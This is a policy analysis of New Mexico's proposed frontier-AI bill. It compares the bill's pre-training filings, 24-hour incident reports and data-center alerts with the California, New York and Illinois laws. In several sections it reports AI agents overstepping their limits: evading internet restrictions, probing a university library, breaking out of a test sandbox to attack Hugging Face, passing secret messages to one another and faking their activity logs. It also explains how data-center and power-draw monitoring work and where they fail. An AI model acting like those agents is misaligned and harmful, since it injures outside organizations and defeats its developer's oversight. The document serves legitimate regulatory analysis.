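The security and monitoring plans would probably be the most useful part, because the developer can describe them accurately in advance and an outsider can check them. Security was one reason Anthropic recently postponed the pretraining of its next flagship model, the first and most expensive stage of training, from November 2026 to January 2027. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company had not yet met the higher standard of alignment and security it had set for its next generation of models. During the delay it has been moving sensitive training to isolated computing clusters, and it has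 dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. A state official reading a pre-training assessment would want to know about this kind of work.

Reports also leave out whether the state could object to an assessment or would only receive it. The word "submit" weakly suggests that it would only receive it. In that case, the office would have 30 days to read the document and ask questions, but the company could start training on schedule whatever the answers were. If the office could object, the filing would become a kind of license to train, which no state now requires on safety grounds. Thirty days would be very little time for a new office to judge a technical plan of that size, so an office with the power to object would probably also need a way to extend the deadline.

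Some in the industry would accept such a power in principle. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts risk assessments first among five principles for AI legislation. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), he wants companies to assess risks when they start training a new frontier model, when they start using it internally and when they release it, and he wants authorities to be able to halt training under clear procedures. The draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress earlier in the fall proposed a narrower power. As Baker Botts describes it, only the Department of Commerce could seek to block a model, and only by asking a federal judge to do so over a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage.

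### When other laws require a filing

SB 53 would not require any document at the start of the June 1 training run. California might first learn of the new model from a quarterly summary of internal-use risks, and the transparency report would not be due until release, perhaps many months later. Illinois developers must describe how they review risks before deployment or extensive internal use, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Deployment and extensive internal use both come after much or all of the training.

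The closest existing rule to New Mexico's is Article 52 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires a developer to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model meets the conditions for "systemic risk". The act presumes systemic risk when training uses more than 10^25 operations. The developer must give notice within two weeks of the model meeting the conditions or of learning that it will. Since developers allocate computing power in advance, they can often know that a model will meet the conditions before training ends, and sometimes before it begins.

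The European notification differs from New Mexico's filing in content and timing. Under the European rules, the developer notifies the Commission that a model is, or will be, above the threshold, and may argue that the model nevertheless poses no systemic risk. A separate article requires the developer to assess and reduce the risks. The notification deadline depends on when the developer knows that the model is or will be above the threshold, so the Commission may get no notice before training starts. New Mexico would require developers to file the risk assessment itself at least 30 days before training starts.

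*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes an emerging consensus on frontier regulation that centers on published safety frameworks. A separate assessment before each large training run would go beyond that consensus.

### Can a developer forecast what a model will do?

Developers can forecast pretraining loss fairly well. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. A developer can train a series of small models, plot how the loss falls as compute rises, and extend the curve to the large training run. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and says developers can use it to forecast a model's strength after pretraining.

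A state would want to know something more specific, such as whether the model will be able to break into computer systems, and loss is a poor guide to that. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, compares its models by loss. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason productively in steps. Below 0.8, OpenAI's models have shown what Pachocki calls transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. Pachocki wants developers to adopt the measure as a shared basis for safety standards, but he stresses that it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at those levels.

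Reinforcement learning adds to the uncertainty, because it comes after pretraining and can greatly improve a model while its pretraining loss stays the same. Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one number. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
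|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by up to 22 points. GPT-4.5 has the best loss of the four but only the third-best score, so a regulator who judged by loss would have worried about GPT-4.5 before o3. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet also have nearly identical losses, but they score 130, 133 and 140.

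AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, according to OpenAI's graph, pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all the progress in that period came from later stages of training. He also notes that loss figures vary with the data and with how a developer splits text into tokens, which makes companies hard to compare.

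Developers' own expectations can also be wrong. In Transformer's 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, an analyst at the research group Epoch AI, said he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Claude model and saw this as a disaster. That error was harmless because OpenAI had overestimated its model, but a developer could also underestimate one.

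A pre-training assessment could therefore be precise about compute and safeguards, but its account of future abilities would be an educated guess.

### The case for filing early

The best argument for an early filing is that a model can do harm before its release. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 included an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente*. No transparency report would have been due for that prototype, so a law that requires its main disclosures at release offers little protection against such accidents. Security also has to be ready on the first day of training, because a thief can copy a partly trained model.

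OpenAI has since accepted part of the argument. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August 2026 the company asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor frontier models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI did not propose that companies file anything before training.

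The Hugging Face case also shows a weakness in New Mexico's plan. The break-in happened while OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills, when at least one of them was already highly capable. An assessment filed 30 days before training would have been well out of date by then. It would have helped only if it had described how OpenAI would contain the models in later tests and OpenAI had followed it. Amodei's proposal handles this better by adding an assessment at the start of internal use. KANW's report on New Mexico's plan mentions only the assessment before training.

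### Objections to it

Developers can plan for a model's risks before training even though they cannot say what it will be able to do. Builders and chemical plants plan for events they cannot predict by assuming something worse than they expect. A developer could likewise assume that its new model will be clearly better at hacking than the last one, describe safeguards to match, and commit to tests at set points during the training run. For this to work, the bill must ask for safeguards and test dates. If it asked only for predicted risks, critics would be right to object that developers were filing guesses.

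It is also hard to say when training begins. Developers constantly run small experiments and keep training finished models. Pachocki writes that progress in algorithms can blur the distinction between the phases of training. The smaller model in the calculation above could start well below a threshold of 10^26 and cross it a year later through reinforcement learning, when it would be too late for its developer to file 30 days before training began.

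Large pretraining runs do have a start date, however. Anthropic, for example, moved one from November to January and continued its smaller research runs in the meantime. For later stages, the bill could require a new filing before any training that the developer expects to take a model's total over the threshold. Drafters would still have to decide what happens when a developer changes its plans after filing. Companies would write their assessments as vaguely as possible if every change restarted the 30 days, but they could file one plan and carry out another if no change did.

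The third difficulty is trade secrets. An assessment could reveal when a company will train its next model, how much hardware it will use and which methods it will follow, all of which developers guard closely. McCandlish said that publishing even Anthropic's general statement about compute hurt the company competitively, though he thought the subject had become too important to keep quiet about. California's SB 53 exempts the summaries of internal-use risks from the state's public records law and limits access to officials who need to see them. New Mexico could do the same, but its bill would need an explicit exemption from the state's Inspection of Public Records Act, and the office would need security good enough to protect the plans of several of the world's most valuable companies. The public would then know only that a company had filed, unless the bill also required a redacted summary.

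In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz writes that he supports mandatory risk assessments and has learned a good deal from those that companies already publish, but does not see how to specify one that would be hard to game. He points out that Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with SB 53 alongside its own safety policy, and he takes this as evidence that a company will, if necessary, submit one document to satisfy the law and use another in practice. He also asks who would audit the assessments and decide whether they were good enough, which New Mexico's officials have not said.

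The advantage of an early filing over a report at release is that the developer must make its predictions before it knows the results. If it predicts that a model will be unable to break into protected systems, and later tests show that the model can, the state has a dated prediction to compare with the results. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53 by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, describes that law as a way to generate evidence for later policy. A collection of such predictions would be a kind of evidence that no state now has. To make the comparison, New Mexico would also need the test results after training, but the provisions announced on October 1 don't require developers to send them.

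## How would the 24-hour reporting rule work?

Under the New Mexico plan, an AI company would have 24 hours to report a loss-of-control incident. KANW reported that the duty would cover incidents "like the one that targeted UNM", but gave few other details. The bill's text must still specify what counts as an incident, when the 24 hours begin, whether the company has to warn the target, and who may read the report. California, New York and Illinois have already specified these points, and under their definitions OpenAI would almost certainly not have had to report what happened with the library.

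### What counts as a "critical safety incident"

The three laws define the term in almost identical words. In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), it means any of four events:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm, which takes a single incident with more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in property damage.
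- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation that aims to bring out such behavior, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

New York also excludes losses in share value from property damage, so a drop in a company's stock price after an incident would not count toward the billion-dollar threshold.

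Every event on the list involves death, injury or enormous damage, except deception of the developer. A near miss therefore counts only if the model deceived its developer, whatever it did to outsiders. If an agent broke into a library and copied every file, but hurt nobody and hid nothing from its developer, that would not be a critical safety incident in any of the three states.

Even people close to the law can overlook the deception clause. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing on August 10, omits it and describes the reportable incidents as those that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage.

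### Deadlines in the four states

The table is based on California's reporting section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, and the texts from the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly. National Law Review gives the same Illinois deadlines for the signed act.

| | California | New York | Illinois | New Mexico, as announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event to report | Critical safety incident | Same definition | Same definition | Loss-of-control incident, definition not reported |
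| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 24 hours |
| Start of the clock | Discovery of the incident | A determination that it occurred, or facts that support a reasonable belief | Facts that support a reasonable belief | Not reported |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | Not reported |
| Duty to tell the target | No | No | No | Not reported |
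| Reports open to public records requests | No | No | No | Not reported |
| First yearly summary of incidents | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 | Not reported |

New Mexico's 24-hour rule would apply to every loss-of-control incident, while the existing 24-hour rules apply only when a critical safety incident puts someone in imminent danger. Under the existing rules, the warning goes to whichever authority suits the emergency, such as the police. Most critical safety incidents involve a death or an injury by definition, so the warning would often come after someone had already been hurt.

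The reports are short. On California's form, a developer gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to. All three laws let a developer follow a federal reporting rule instead, if the state has designated one that is roughly equivalent or stricter. New York would still require copies of the reports.

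### The university case under the three laws

SB 53 was already in force when the agents probed the library on May 25 and 26. Suppose the New York and Illinois laws had been in force too.

OpenAI's duty to report would depend first on which model powered the agents, because the three laws require reports only about frontier models. OpenAI has not named the model. If it was trained with no more than 10^26 operations, California and Illinois would encourage a report but not require one. The reporting section of New York's law does not encourage reports about such models.

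If the model was above the threshold, deception is the only event left to consider, since nobody took the model's weights, nobody was injured and the university found no damage. The agents seem to have used a scanning service to get around limits on their internet access, but they could have done so without hiding it. The public records show which addresses they requested but not their reasoning. OpenAI probably could not rely on the exception for evaluations, because if the agents were answering a search question, the exercise tested their research skills rather than their willingness to deceive.

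The last condition is the hardest to meet because the deception has to show a materially higher risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. Seven failed probes for a picture of a sanatorium fall far short of that. An attorney general could argue that the probes belonged to a longer pattern in which agents got better at evading limits, since the statutes list evading a developer's control as one of the ways a model could cause a catastrophe. That argument would need evidence from inside OpenAI, and under all three laws the company first decides whether to report.

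A failed intrusion that injures nobody therefore meets none of the definitions, unless the model also deceived its developer in a way that suggests a risk of catastrophe.

### California's answer on Hugging Face

California has already considered a far worse case, the attack on Hugging Face. At the August 10 hearing, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office told the site that SB 53 was not meant to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, the vetoed SB 1047, would have covered the attack.

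Other readings than Snow's were possible. In July, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examined the deception clause and found every part of it uncertain. The models had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and used stolen information, which might count as deceiving the company. The exception for evaluations arguably did not apply, because the test was meant to measure hacking in a sealed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena thought the catastrophic risk would be the hardest part to establish, because the attack did limited financial damage and caused no physical injury.

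SB 53 excludes only evaluations that aim to elicit the deceptive behavior itself. OpenAI's test was about hacking, so the exclusion does not support the simpler explanation in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

Evidence that came out after the hearing makes it more likely that the agents were deceptive. Arnold and Llerena had noted that nothing public showed whether the agents tried to hide their efforts. According to Mission Local, an investigation published in late August by the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking a log is a fairly clear way to subvert a developer's monitoring. The question of catastrophic risk would remain, but Snow's answer is harder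 to defend than it was on August 10.

### What New Mexico might count

The officials evidently want the library case to count, but the bill's wording could exclude it. According to KANW, the 24-hour duty applies to a "loss-of-control incident", while the state could recover its response costs after a "critical safety incident". The second term comes from the existing laws, which count loss of control only if there is a death or bodily injury. If the drafters also borrowed that requirement, New Mexico's rule would not cover the library case that prompted it.

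They could instead define an incident as any action outside the limits the developer set. This would probably cover the library case, because the agents seem to have evaded limits on their internet access before they sent any probes. But it would reward lax companies, since a developer that set few limits would have few incidents to report.

A definition based on what the model did to an outsider avoids this problem. The bill could borrow wording from OpenAI's proposed amendment to SB 53. In the version that Engadget quotes, developers would watch for conduct that "could bypass" an outsider's security and compromise its confidential data. The word "could" covers some failed attempts. But OpenAI might still argue that its agents' probes could not have bypassed anything and that an old photograph is not confidential. To be sure of covering the library, the bill should refer to any attempt to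 gain unauthorized access to someone else's system, successful or not.

Arnold and Llerena would go further and require reports of whatever is most likely to change the government's understanding of the risks, including unexpected behavior, signs of advanced ability in fields such as biology and hacking, and safety or security failures. Developers would have to report loss of control or deception, but also incidents that involved neither, because officials often cannot tell whether a model deceived its developer until they have the information that a report is supposed to provide. The library probes would easily qualify as unexpected behavior.

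The bill must also specify where an incident has to happen to be reportable. New York's act applies to models with a link to the state, and its reporting section does not require the incident to occur there. If New Mexico did the same, its office would receive reports of intrusions in Australia. If the bill covered only targets in New Mexico, developers would have to work out where each target was, which is not always obvious. For example, the university owns the Valmora collection, but an outside company hosts it.

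### When the 24 hours begin

Serrato said companies should report incidents "as soon as they find them", which suggests that the 24-hour period would start at discovery. If it started when the incident happened, OpenAI would have had to report by May 27, whether or not anyone there knew what the agents had done.

OpenAI has not said when it discovered the probes. It knew about them by September 23, when it told the New York Times that it had contacted the university. Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May, but that activity may not have involved the library. The METR and Redwood investigation could not determine when OpenAI found the probes, because OpenAI limited it to June 26 through July 13 and the investigators agreed not to examine how well the company had responded to what it knew.

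Transluce's report came on September 23, 120 days after the second day of the probes, May 26. The next table shows when a report would have been due for three possible discovery dates, assuming each state's definition covered the incident.

| If OpenAI discovered the probes on | New Mexico | New York and Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 26, while they were happening | May 27 | May 29 | June 10 |
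| July 21, when it disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack | July 22 | July 24 | August 5 |
| September 23, from Transluce's report | September 24 | September 26 | October 8 |

If OpenAI discovered the probes in May, New Mexico's rule would have required a report to the state 119 days before the news broke. If it discovered them on July 21, the report would have been due 63 days before. If OpenAI learned of the probes from Transluce, the report would have been due a day after the newspaper article, and the company's silence over the summer would have been lawful. The date of discovery therefore shifts the report by as much as four months, compared with two weeks for the choice between a 24-hour and a 15-day deadline.

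The drafters should take at least as much care over the word "discover" as over the number of hours. OpenAI's systems presumably logged the requests as the agents made them. A monitoring program may have flagged them later, an employee may have read the flag later still, and the company may have needed a further meeting to decide that the event was serious. SB 53 does not specify which of these steps counts as discovery. In New York and Illinois, the reporting period starts once the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so a company cannot extend the deadline by delaying its formal conclusion.

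The federal HIPAA rule on breaches of health records is stricter. It treats a breach as discovered on the first day the organization knew of it or would have known with reasonable diligence. If New Mexico's bill had a similar clause, and the state could show that a competent monitoring system would have caught the probes, OpenAI could have missed the reporting deadline even if nobody there had noticed them.

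### Telling the target and the public

Both officials complained that the university had to learn of the attempt from a newspaper. Reporting to the state would not necessarily fix that. None of the three existing laws requires a developer to notify an organization its model has attacked, and KANW mentions no such duty in New Mexico's plan. The NMDOJ would surely have called a state university, but a private company in Albuquerque would depend on a new office to pass the report on quickly.

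Data breach laws do not fill this gap, because they put the duty to disclose on the organization that lost the data. As far as the university knows, it lost no data, so it had nothing to disclose. When an AI agent attacks, the developer may be the only party that knows what happened, and sending the target the same short notice that goes to the state would take little extra work. OpenAI sent its notice to Australia to a public mailbox, so the bill should also require the developer to reach someone responsible for the target's systems.

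All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. New Mexico has good reason to do the same at first, because a report might describe a security flaw that the target has not yet fixed. But the public would then learn little. California's yearly summary, which goes to the legislature and the governor, will be anonymous and aggregated. Under a confidential 24-hour rule, the state might have known about the library in May, while New Mexicans might still have waited to learn about it from Transluce.

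Arnold and Llerena point out that outside experts did much of the useful analysis of the Hugging Face attack, and did it in public. The bill could keep each report confidential until the target has had time to repair its systems and then require a public summary.

### Is 24 hours too short?

A company that has just found an intrusion may not know how it happened, what the model accessed or whether the model was its own. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the July attack days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own testing. A report written in the first 24 hours could easily lack detail and could be wrong.

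Older rules on cyber incidents mostly allow more time. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, passed by Congress in 2022, sets a deadline of 72 hours after an organization reasonably believes a serious incident has occurred, and 24 hours for ransom payments. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016, allows 72 hours for reporting breaches of personal data and lets organizations supply the details in stages. The EU's NIS2 directive of 2022, which covers essential services such as energy and transport, requires only an early warning within 24 hours, followed by a fuller notification within 72 hours of discovery and a final report about a month after that notification.

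A 24-hour deadline is therefore workable if the first report can be little more than an alert. New Mexico would then have to require a second report, which the three existing laws do not. According to Arnold and Llerena, a short statement about Hugging Face would have left out details such as how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions the models had, how long OpenAI took to notice and whether there had been earlier warning signs. The bill should also protect a company whose first report turns out to be mistaken. SB 53's ban on misleading claims about catastrophic risk already exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

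Arnold and Llerena would reserve rapid reports for the few incidents that call for an immediate response, and they think even events like the Hugging Face attack may allow a more relaxed schedule. That seems right once an attack is over, but speed matters while one is under way. The models carried out 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13, according to the Assembly's background paper. If OpenAI had noticed on July 9, a 24-hour rule would have required a report by July 10, with most of the attack still to come. A 72-hour rule would have allowed until July 12, and California's 15-day rule until July 24. The bill could keep the 24-hour deadline for intrusions that are still under way or that the developer cannot confirm have ended, and allow 72 hours for the rest.

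### Too many reports for a small office

A definition broad enough to include seven failed probes would also include many other incidents. OpenAI has already notified dozens of organizations about its models' behavior, and it expects its review of past activity to take months. Under a flat 24-hour rule, each case it found would have its own reporting deadline.

The number of reports a developer must file would depend on how the bill counts incidents. In the Hugging Face case, about 1,200 agents found a message board that they used to communicate, and 700 of them joined the attack. That could count as one incident or 700. The bill should treat related actions by a developer's agents as a single incident, with one report that the developer updates.

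Companies could report less serious events in a periodic list, which Arnold and Llerena favor partly because it costs companies less. They would also let companies combine and anonymize these reports, so that a developer does not suffer for searching thoroughly for incidents. A list would suit the library case if OpenAI found the probes long after they had ended, but the university should still get its own notice immediately.

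Someone would have to sort all this information. Singer and colleagues write that how California sorts incident information is one of the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. California already has an emergency office whose cybersecurity center shares threat intelligence with federal, local and private partners. New Mexico's monitoring office does not exist yet, and the officials have not said how many people it would employ.

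Still, there is a good argument for collecting reports of small incidents. The library probes looked trivial on their own, but Transluce could see that they mattered because it had records of similar behavior at other sites, including Data USA two days later. An office that received only reports of serious harm could not notice such a pattern.

### Incidents that nobody looks for

A duty to report problems a company discovers does not require the company to look for them. It may even discourage looking, since a developer with good monitoring would file more reports and attract more scrutiny than a careless rival.

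A developer can miss incidents in its own tests. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed its past cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations. It published them on July 30, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure. If the reporting deadline ran from discovery, Anthropic would not have had to report these cases until it chose to look for them and found them. When KQED reported on the attack in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had disclosed any failure to contain a model. KQED noted that this did not mean the others had had no failures, and Meta later disclosed incidents of its own.

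The remedy is to require monitoring as well as reporting. OpenAI's proposed change to SB 53 would do this for models in training or under evaluation. New Mexico could adopt that requirement and extend it to agents in ordinary use. It could also require developers to keep logs of what their agents do on the internet, and add the "reasonable diligence" standard from the health records rule. KANW's account of the plan includes none of these measures.

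It is too early to tell how well the reporting duty in California's SB 53 works. No count of the reports filed under the law appears to be public, and the first yearly summary is not due until January 2027. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. She also said it was "no secret" that no frontier company met the thresholds for an incident report when the law passed. If the summary lists no incidents, it could be because none met the definition, because companies failed to notice them, or because companies noticed them and did not report them.

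## What would data centers have to report?

Data center owners in New Mexico would have to alert the state if they detect "anomalous" use by an AI company customer, or face financial penalties. AI companies train and run their models in data centers, so these alerts would give the state a second source of information alongside the 24-hour rule, which depends on developers to notice and report incidents.

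Torrez and Serrato have not publicly defined "anomalous". KANW reported no deadline for the alert and did not report whether owners would have to look for anomalies. The words "if they detect" suggest that owners would not have to. If so, the alert requirement could discourage monitoring, as the 24-hour rule might.

### Landlord, cloud operator and AI company

Up to three kinds of company share a large AI data center. The landlord owns the building and its power and cooling equipment. The cloud operator installs the servers and rents out their computing power, and the AI company runs its software on them. One company can fill all three roles, as Google does when it trains its own models in its own buildings.

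| | Can usually observe | Usually cannot observe |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Power draw and heat in each building, equipment faults | What the chips are computing |
| Cloud operator | Which chips a customer uses and for how long, their power draw, the volume of network traffic, the bill | The customer's code and data, and how its models behave |
| AI company | Its own code, data, models and logs | Incidents that its monitoring misses |

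Cloud operators already keep most of the records in the middle row. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists chip-hours, chip types, network layout, power draw and bandwidth among the data operators collect for billing, improving their service and detecting fraud. Ansari rates this kind of monitoring as deployable today. Its main limit is that each operator sees only its own machines, so nobody can add up the work of a customer that rents from several operators.

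### Who would report at Project Jupiter?

Project Jupiter, a campus under construction at Santa Teresa in Doña Ana County, has all three layers. Its developer, STACK, announced that the site would provide more than a gigawatt for AI work (STACK Infrastructure, 2025). The asset manager Blue Owl owns STACK, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026). When the companies announced the deal, the Albuquerque Journal reported that Oracle's cloud business would lease the campus for 18 years, with OpenAI as the primary client.

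Under the bill's reported wording, the duty might fall on nobody in this arrangement. STACK or Blue Owl could say that it has no AI company as a customer, only Oracle, a cloud company. Oracle could say that it is only a tenant, and its *New Mexico Environment Department Letter* (2026) describes it as one. Doña Ana County might count as an owner because of its $165 billion in industrial revenue bonds for the project. New Mexico counties usually take legal title to what such bonds finance and lease it back to the company.

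Oracle is the obvious company to make responsible for reporting, since it will assign the chips to OpenAI and see how heavily OpenAI uses them. The bill could place this duty on whoever supplies computing power to an AI company, and require the landlord only to preserve its power records.

Project Jupiter will have little to report for some time. More than 4,000 people were working on the site in October, and the buildings were nearly complete but had no power, according to KRWG's *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (2026). The proposed natural gas fuel cell plant still lacked an air quality permit, and the state had scheduled a weeklong hearing starting December 7. Oracle has notified the developer that power delays might excuse Oracle from some payments, although it says the project remains on schedule. The campus is due to open in 2028,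 so a law passed in 2027 could take effect before any computing happens there.

### What a sudden change in load might mean

Suppose that in 2028 OpenAI is training a model at Project Jupiter on chips that draw 600 megawatts, about a quarter of the campus's planned 2.45 gigawatts (The Straits Times, *HSBC offloads US$300m in troubled data centre loan at steep discount*). At 2 a.m. the draw falls to 200 megawatts for ten minutes, then returns to 600.

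Yucca Growth Infrastructure, the separate company developing the on-site power system, would see power demand drop by 400 megawatts. STACK might see which buildings were drawing less power. Oracle could see that OpenAI's chips were on but nearly idle, and perhaps that a network switch had failed. Only OpenAI would know for certain that the failure had interrupted the training run and that its engineers had restarted it from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model.

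Large swings in power use are normal during training because thousands of chips work and pause in step. A drop could also mean that a run has finished, that the developer has switched to testing, or that a cooling pump has broken.

It could also mean that an intruder, or a model acting outside its limits, had stopped one job and was about to start another. The power curve might look the same in either case. Since the ordinary causes are much more common, nearly every alert based on load alone would be a false alarm. Oracle could rule out many of them by asking OpenAI what happened, but then the state would again be relying on the developer's word.

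### Detecting a training run

Recent research on monitoring through data centers mostly addresses the narrower question of whether a set of chips is training a model or doing something else. The results are fairly encouraging.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method of looking for training in the power draw of a whole facility. In each step of a training run, the chips first compute, which takes a lot of power, and then exchange results, which takes less. This cycle repeats about once a second, so the power draw has a regular pulse. The speed of the pulse drifts as chips overheat or slow down, and the method tracks these changes. The method needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second, far more than a billing meter normally records.

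When the operator made no attempt to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of runs from five minutes of data, with a false alarm rate of 1%. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a meter that checked each one separately would raise about three false alarms a day. Combining the evidence over a whole day reduced this to 3 false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. But all of the data came from a computer model of a data center. Kimpson and colleagues warn that the method detects a regular schedule of work, which a faulty controller or a steady cycle of user requests could also produce.

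A cloud operator can take readings from the chips themselves. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) built a classifier from nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as temperature, power draw and memory use. None of these readings reveals the customer's code, data or model weights. The classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy over 1,404 test runs. However, the largest machines tested had eight chips, while a frontier training run uses many thousands.

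The classifier wrongly flagged 3.06% of the runs that were not training, and caught 98.9% of those that were. Suppose an operator applies it to 1,000 jobs, of which 20 are training runs:

false alarms = 980 × 0.0306 ≈ 30

correct detections = 20 × 0.989 ≈ 20

About three in five flags would be wrong, even though the classifier is very accurate. Rahman and Tajdari point out that an operator can raise the threshold to avoid flagging legitimate work, but the classifier would then miss some training. Heavy penalties for a missed alert would push operators to lower the threshold, and the new state office would have to read the extra reports.

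### Checking the filing before training

At a campus built for AI training, a training run is not an anomaly. But a large run that nobody had told the state about would be one, if the bill's 30-day filing rule applied to it. Data centers could help the state check that rule, and the cloud operator's ordinary records would be enough for a rough estimate:

operations = chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds

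For 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second and achieve 40% of that speed for 30 days, this gives:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^26

The run would barely exceed the threshold in the other states' laws. If each chip needed 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, the cluster would draw 150 megawatts, about 6% of Project Jupiter's planned capacity. STACK could easily overlook the run among other jobs, but Oracle would have the chip-hours on its invoices.

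Ansari describes a similar proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim. Computing providers would keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. In New Mexico, the operator could send these totals to the monitoring office, which would compare them with the developers' filings. Oracle would then not need to see OpenAI's confidential risk assessment. The totals would still include user requests as well as training, so a high number would justify only a question to the developer.

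### Detecting a misbehaving agent

The reporting duty would do little against the kind of incident that led to the bill. Seven probes of a library website require negligible computing. To a cloud operator, they would have looked like a few short connections to a web-scanning service, among the millions that a large customer makes. Even full records of power, chips and traffic would not show that the agent had switched from requesting a photograph to testing for security flaws.

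Nobody has published the location of the computers that ran the agents, so they are also not known to have been in New Mexico. They cannot have been at Project Jupiter, which still had no power five months later. The state would most likely have learned nothing about the attempt on the university from requiring data centers to report.

Larger misuse might be easier to detect, but *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) casts doubt on this too. The paper discusses automated monitoring for unusual amounts of inference, the computing that a finished model uses to answer requests and carry out tasks. Such monitoring could in principle reveal someone using AI to search for software vulnerabilities on a large scale. In practice, the extra computing might not be unusual enough for a cloud provider to notice, and heavy use by agents is now routine.

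Network traffic offers somewhat better clues. If OpenAI told Oracle that a cluster for hacking tests had no internet access, Oracle could treat any outside connection from it as an anomaly. A large outgoing transfer might mean someone was stealing a model. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 27 minutes. But developers also copy models and data between sites for legitimate reasons, so the operator would need to know which destinations the customer had approved.

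### Customer confidentiality

Monitoring what the models do would produce better alerts, but it would be much more intrusive. OpenAI would not want Oracle to read its code, and its users would not want Oracle to read their conversations. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) considers having cloud providers report very large uses of inference. It concludes that this would be more intrusive than watching for training runs, because the provider would have to learn something about what the computing was for.

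*Beyond Training* (2026) also finds that the privacy problem is worse for inference, since monitoring individual queries affects a model's users and monitoring a training run does not. New Mexico can avoid most of this problem by limiting the reporting duty to metadata such as chip-hours and traffic volumes. Even metadata could reveal a developer's training schedule to competitors, so the alerts would need the same exemption from public records requests as the pre-training filings. Companies might still object on constitutional grounds to reporting on their customers.

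### The federal rule proposed in 2024

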